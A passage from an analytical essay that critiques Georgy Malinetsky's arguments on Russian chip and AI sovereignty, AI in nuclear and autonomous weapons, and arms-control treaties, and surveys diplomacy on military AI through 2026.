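| Wafer diameter | 12 inches | 0.5 inches |
| Output per month | 1.4–3.5 million chips | 10,000–40,000 chips |
| Time to make a batch | 1–2 months | 1 day to 1 week |
| Clean rooms | Yes | No |

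He concludes that Russia can do a great deal quite cheaply. The saving is smaller than it looks, because a minifab also makes far fewer chips. The investment per chip of monthly output is about $500 for the minifab and $1,400–2,100 for the megafab, so the minifab is three or four times cheaper on this measure, not hundreds of times. It would take 35 to 140 minifabs to match the output of even the smaller megafab.

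Chip size is a bigger problem for AI. A half-inch wafer is 12.7 mm across, with an area of about 127 mm², and the largest square chip that fits on it is about 9 mm on a side, or 81 mm². The chip in Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, has an area of 814 mm², more than six times that of the whole wafer. Nvidia's newer accelerators join two chips, each about as large as the H100's.

Engineers can split a large processor into smaller chips and connect them, but the circuit elements here would be too large for that to work. Dmitriev wrote that minifabs were only approaching the best Russian results, so 90 nanometres is a generous assumption. An Intel processor made at that level in 2004 had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, an 81 mm² chip would hold about 90 million transistors, and matching the H100's 80 billion would take about 900 chips. This estimate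 does not account for the power the chips would use or the time they would lose passing data to each other.

Minifabs could still be useful. Dmitriev recommended them for small batches, and a country under sanctions needs many simple chips for sensors, machinery and student training. But minifabs would not give the country the hardware behind modern AI, which Malinetsky calls the future of computing.

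### Following others and leading them

In the conclusions to his chapter on the economy, Malinetsky writes that Russia must go forward instead of repeating what others have done. He then says that Russia's position is easier than the leader's, because the leader had to try ten technologies and "for many tasks we already know the answer". The second argument makes the plan look affordable, but a country that uses known answers is repeating others' work. Even if everything went to schedule, Russia would be ten years behind in 2030, which isn't sovereignty by Malinetsky's own definition.

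Malinetsky could best defend his plan by pointing to the Soviet atomic project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had obtained. Soviet scientists then did original work, and in 1954 they connected the world's first nuclear power station to a public grid. So a country that starts by copying can later take the lead. However, the comparison is weaker for processors, because a bomb four years behind the American one still deterred an attack, while a processor ten years behind has to compete with much better ones that keep improving.

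If Russia needs to be best in several fields, it would do better to start with those where it is already strong, such as nuclear power. Computing, where it is 20 years behind, is about the most expensive choice. The best argument for Russian chips is that sanctions can cut off foreign ones. TSMC stopped making processors for Russian computers the day after the invasion of Ukraine. Even mediocre domestic chips would help with that, so the government's modest definition of sovereignty supports the Computer Project better than Malinetsky's does.

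### Sovereignty in AI

The government has continued to pursue its own version of technological sovereignty. DFRLab's *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism* (2024) described technological isolation as something Moscow both faced and wanted. In December 2024 the State Duma passed a law on technological policy with sovereignty as an aim, according to the news report *Принят закон о технологической политике* (2024) ("Law on Technological Policy Passed").

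In March 2025 developers in Zelenograd, the centre of Russian microelectronics, announced a lithography machine built with a Belarusian partner. It prints patterns on wafers at 350 nanometres, a level that leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s. Malinetsky is right that Russia needs its own machines, but this one suggests it is still far behind. That November Putin called for a national task force on generative AI and said Russia should not depend on foreign models.

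Diplomacy on AI has gone more slowly. By May 2026 the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, had prepared a joint statement on responsible AI. Konstantin Pantserev (2026), a political scientist in St Petersburg, discusses the statement in *Технологии искусственного интеллекта как основа обеспечения технологического суверенитета* ("AI Technologies as a Basis for Ensuring Technological Sovereignty") and notes that the members still had no common AI policy and that only Russia and Kazakhstan had national AI strategies.

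Pantserev thinks a sovereign country needs its own language models and data centres. He worries that models trained on Western texts spread Western values, and that America could block access to data stored there. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan have built models in their own languages, but based them on Llama, made by the American company Meta. He proposes an alliance of AI developers across the union, with shared data centres and a family of models covering every member's state language. This would spread the cost. However, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are also discussing a Turkic model with Turkey.

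Malinetsky's estimate that Russia is about a year behind is too generous. He bases it on release dates, since Western models came out in 2022 and those of Yandex and Sber in 2023. That shows when Russian developers started, not how good their models are now. His count of data centres is also a poor measure of computing power. It puts Russia fifteenth, with 183, but it puts China, with 369, below Britain and Germany, although China has more computing power than either.

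Vladimir Betelin (2024), a member of the Academy of Sciences, begins with reliability in *Научные проблемы обеспечения технологического суверенитета в области технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("Scientific Problems of Ensuring Technological Sovereignty in AI Technologies"). He wants Russia to use domestic neural networks for which mathematicians have proved convergence and stability, which roughly means that the method settles on an answer and that small changes in the input do not change that answer much. His example is Aida, a system for Moscow clinics that identified 95 common diagnoses with 87% accuracy in tests. At 15 million visits a year, he calculates, a 13% error rate would produce about two million wrong diagnoses, almost thirty times the 70,000 medical errors that the health ministry reports. The comparison is unfair, because officials do not record every wrong diagnosis a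 doctor makes, and doctors can reject Aida's suggestions.

Betelin also treats foreign origin and missing proofs as one problem. Aida uses the transformer, a published network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Replacing it with a Russian design would not by itself make Aida more predictable, and nobody has proofs of this kind for large language models. If Russia insisted on them, it would have to give up most of modern AI.

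His demand for evidence of economic benefit is much more useful. Federal agencies spent 19.1 billion roubles on AI from 2019 to 2023, 59% of it on equipment and software, but the official report he examined has no data on the results of their research and development. AI systems in factories also disappointed, including one that could not reliably identify the colours of wires. Betelin would fund AI only where it beats existing methods on cost and time. Malinetsky should adopt that test before multiplying AI spending by at least 200, as he proposes.

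However, neither Betelin nor Pantserev says much about chips. A Russian model in a Russian data centre still runs on whatever processors its owner can buy, and Malinetsky is right to worry about that.

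## AI in weapons and his case for treaties

Malinetsky also worries about processors because weapons depend on them. In the monograph he argues that the range, destructive power and speed of weapons have reached their limits. Missiles can hit any point on Earth. A 100-megaton hydrogen bomb would change the geography of its target, and Soviet and American scientists calculated that an exchange of 1,000 megatons would cause a nuclear winter. Laser beams and electronic jamming signals travel at the speed of light. Accuracy can still improve, and it depends on computers and communications.

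His best example comes from Toffler. One F-117 aircraft with one bomb could do a job that took B-17 bombers 4,500 flights and 9,000 bombs in the Second World War. Accuracy matters even for nuclear weapons. The chance that a warhead destroys a hardened target, such as a missile silo, depends on

Y^(2/3)/d²,

where Y is its explosive power and d its typical miss distance. Halving d quadruples this quantity. To get the same gain from a bigger bomb, engineers would have to make it eight times as powerful.

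Zhores Alferov, who shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on semiconductors, once told Malinetsky that electronics determine 80–95% of what a modern weapon can do. In the 2023 talk, Malinetsky says the war in Ukraine has fully proved Alferov right. Such a percentage seems hard to measure, because a guided missile needs both its chips and its explosive, and Alferov was recommending his own field for funding. The war does support the general point, since cheap drones find targets and portable missiles destroy tanks that cost hundreds of times more. But Malinetsky also cites an estimate that bullets caused only 3% of soldiers' deaths and shells and missiles caused the rest, and many of those shells contain no electronics.

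### Retaliation and the Lem barrier

Accurate weapons can upset strategic stability, a lasting balance in which neither side gains by striking first because the other could still retaliate and cause unacceptable damage. Malinetsky measures unacceptable damage by deaths, destroyed industry and contaminated land. He writes that during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked his generals whether they could guarantee that no Soviet bomb would fall on America. They said they could not, and their answer largely determined American policy.

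A country whose rival can destroy most of its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them as soon as it detects an attack. Malinetsky says its leaders would have 45 minutes to decide. An intercontinental missile is usually estimated to arrive in about 30 minutes, and a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Leaders with less time are more tempted to let computers decide.

Malinetsky's main objection to AI in weapons is the Lem barrier, the limit at which weapons decide too fast for anyone to catch their errors. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a history of twenty-first-century weapons in which each new system decided faster than the last whether to attack, where, and how much to hold in reserve. This speed introduced an element of chance that nobody could calculate. Lem wrote that incredibly fast systems make mistakes incredibly fast, and that in the end victory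 looks no different from defeat.

Malinetsky gives a real example, the "Star Wars" missile defence that President Reagan announced in 1983. By the estimates he cites, its software would have taken more than two million person-years to write and debug. That figure matters less now that AI writes code so quickly. His other objection holds up better. Nobody has ever fought such a war, so nobody could test the program under real conditions, and the enemy would do its best to act in ways the programmers had not anticipated.

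He also points to past false alarms of nuclear attack, which he says ended safely only because people were part of the decision. He gives no examples, but two incidents support his claim. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not start with only five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. In November 1979 American computers displayed a training exercise as a real attack, and officers checked other sensors and found that no attack was under way.

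A rough calculation shows how much such people help. Suppose a warning system raises one convincing false alarm a year. If retaliation is automatic, the first alarm starts a war. If officers reject 99% of false alarms, the chance of getting through thirty years without a war is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. That is far better, but it still leaves a 26% chance of war. AI might also help by comparing data from many sensors to reduce the number of false alarms. So this argument is a good reason to keep people in the launch decision, but not to keep AI out of the warning system.

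Some automation may even make the nuclear balance more stable. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders after a strike had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. A leader who trusts such a system can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

### Can AI deal with something new?

Malinetsky also argues that AI systems fail when something unprecedented happens. He calls them "summarisers" that pick the best of the existing solutions.

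His own favourite example, AlphaGo, contradicts this, since Malinetsky and colleagues write that it showed a new style of play that went against centuries of tradition. Two mathematical results from 2026 contradict it more clearly. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the paper constructs an operator for which no such subspace exists. The question had been open for decades, so the model had no known answer to pick. On the same day Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of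 the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work under a mathematician's guidance, according to a December 2026 report in Radar Digital.

The claim that AI only picks among known solutions is therefore false. But in both cases computers checked the proofs, and a failed attempt would have wasted little more than computing time. An officer facing an alarm can't check the answer that way or try again. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a model on, and an enemy would try to feed the model false data. Malinetsky's warning still applies to decisions like that, where nobody can test the answer before acting on it. It also applies to people. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack either, and he later put his odds of being right at fifty-fifty.

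Malinetsky also warns that AI "hallucinates", meaning it states falsehoods as facts. In his account, Alphabet, Google's parent company, held a press conference at which scientists could ask its AI anything about the James Webb Space Telescope. The AI insisted that the telescope had discovered the planets of other stars, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value.

The loss is real, but there was no such press conference. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement for its chatbot Bard, in which a user asked about the telescope's discoveries. Bard answered that it had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Astronomers pointed out the mistake, and the shares fell as investors were also worrying about competition from Microsoft. The true story is more awkward for Malinetsky than his version, because Google's staff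 could have checked the answer before publishing it and still let the mistake through. Having a person in the decision chain helps only if that person has the time and knowledge to challenge the machine's output.

### Jamming, autonomy and swarms

Malinetsky expects armies to make weapons autonomous even if nobody particularly wants them to. A drone needs a radio link to its operator, so the enemy jams the link. Engineers respond by letting the drone find and attack targets by itself. He thinks this will bring instability. He also expects "silicon locusts", swarms of thousands or hundreds of thousands of small machines that could paralyse a large city or a military unit.

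The first part of this has already begun in Ukraine, where some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to the target. But jamming need not always lead to autonomy. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the operator's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits how far a drone can fly, so the pressure for autonomy remains.

Malinetsky doesn't explain the instability, but a simple model can. Suppose each side answers a blow with one r times as large. After n replies, the blow is rⁿ times its original size. If r is below 1, the fighting dies down. If r is 1.2, ten replies make the blow about six times as large. That would take ten days if people replied once a day, which leaves time for a telephone call, but only ten seconds if machines replied once a second. In this model, escalation depends on r, but faster replies leave no time for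 anyone to lower it.

In a 2025 article, Malinetsky and colleagues went further, arguing that humans are now the slowest part of many weapon systems and also need protection. They write that people are powerless against a swarm, so machines must fight machines. Yet in the same article they want AI to be an assistant with clearly limited and regulated powers, and the monograph credits people with preventing nuclear war.

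These views are compatible if people make the decisions that can start or widen a war and machines handle the defence that follows. Navies already divide the work this way with the American Phalanx gun. Its crew decides when to switch it on, and it can then track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because sailors would be too slow. A commander could likewise release a defensive swarm within a fixed area and for a fixed time.

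The line is harder to maintain when small weapons can threaten nuclear ones. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in lorries and used them against air bases, destroying several bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. If an autonomous swarm did the same in a crisis between nuclear powers, the country under attack might take it for the start of a disarming strike. A few cheap drones could then escalate the crisis towards nuclear war without any person having decided to escalate it.

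Malinetsky adds that states build many weapons mainly to draw a rival into ruinous spending. He quotes Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two sides keep adding satellites in higher orbits to protect their communications, until neither can leave the race. His warning is sensible but hard to reconcile with his own plan to increase Russia's AI spending at least 200-fold, which a rival trying to exhaust Russia would welcome. He needs some way to tell which foreign weapons Russia must match and which it can ignore. The fact that leading countries have a weapon is not enough reason to match it, because weapons built to exhaust a rival are meant to provoke that response.

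### What Bill Joy wrote

Malinetsky writes that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, surveyed experts and found that humanity would have a 30–50% chance of survival if weapons came to combine genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

Joy's essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired magazine in 2000, contains no such survey. Joy instead cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Malinetsky seems to have turned a 30% chance of extinction into a 30% chance of survival. Leslie's estimate also covered all threats to humanity, not just weapons.

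The correct figures are still alarming if one trusts them, but they are only two men's guesses. Joy also proposed a more drastic remedy than Malinetsky does. He wanted humanity to give up some lines of research, while Malinetsky wants treaties to restrain the arms industry and wants Russia to lead in biotechnology and computing.

### Treaties now, or strength first?

Malinetsky wants states to study the computers behind strategic weapons and sign agreements about them before an accident makes the need obvious. He has good reason to believe in treaties. In the talk he says Soviet and American negotiators cut the number of nuclear warheads more than fourfold, and in the monograph he credits them with limiting missiles and missile defences together and so sparing both countries a ruinous arms race for years. He lists ten agreements from 1970 to 2010, although two of them, SALT II and START II,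 never entered into force. He blames the United States for leaving nearly all such treaties. It did leave several, but Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023.

He draws two conflicting lessons from this history. The first is that states agree more easily before a weapon exists than after armies have it, so Russia should negotiate now. The second is that strong states have little need to bargain with weak ones, so Russia must first multiply its computing power. His Computer Project would take decades, and by then armies would have deployed the weapons he wants to limit.

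The first lesson has good support. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. The second is weaker. The first treaty on his own list, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, counts against it because it shows that unequal states can agree when each gains from the other's restraint. States without nuclear weapons signed partly because they did not want their neighbours to get the bomb, and the nuclear powers signed because they did not want more rivals.

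Russia also does not need to match America's computers to negotiate over the most dangerous use of AI, which is in nuclear launch decisions. The two countries' nuclear arsenals are about the same size, and a mistaken launch by either side would be a disaster for both. Each has an interest in the other keeping people in the launch decision, regardless of which has the better language model.

Malinetsky's other condition for a treaty is that each side can check whether the other obeys it. He concedes that this is much harder with cyber weapons. A nuclear weapon takes a whole industry to build, and instruments can detect a test from far away, whereas a small group of scientists and engineers can make a destructive program. Autonomous weapons pose a similar problem, because a software update can remove the operator's role without changing how a drone looks. He answers that a difficult approach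 is still worth trying when there is no alternative. That is fair, but his answer leaves open what the treaty should contain. Limits on things that inspectors can count, such as launchers, would be easier to check than limits on code. States could also agree to report accidents and keep emergency lines open, which helps even when neither side can inspect the other's software.

### Arms control in 2026

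New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement. The American government wanted a deal that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

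On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kimball thinks this is useful but far from enough, because the five oldest nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

Russia was much less keen on talks about autonomous weapons. In the same week, states met in Geneva to review the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they had banned blinding lasers. According to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), Russia delayed the opening by disputing observers' rights. A clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

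Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the last night of the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

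Russia therefore resisted the kind of early agreement that Malinetsky recommends. It had taken a different position on cyberspace, and he notes with approval that its foreign ministry wants universal and legally binding rules there. His second lesson could excuse the delay in Geneva, since a country that thinks it is behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts limits. But the leading countries can use the same years to get further ahead.

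The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss AI directly. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that promise,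 so it is unclear what either country would have to do.

These exchanges fit Malinetsky's view that the strong negotiate with their equals. The United States discusses AI with China, its only close rival, and Russia is not a party to those arrangements. But equality has not been enough to save nuclear arms control. Russia's nuclear arsenal still matches America's, yet the two countries have no treaty limiting them. If Russia wants a say on military AI soon, its best chance is probably the nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen. Russia already has a place in that dialogue, and it doesn't need new chip factories to propose a written rule that only people may order a nuclear launch.
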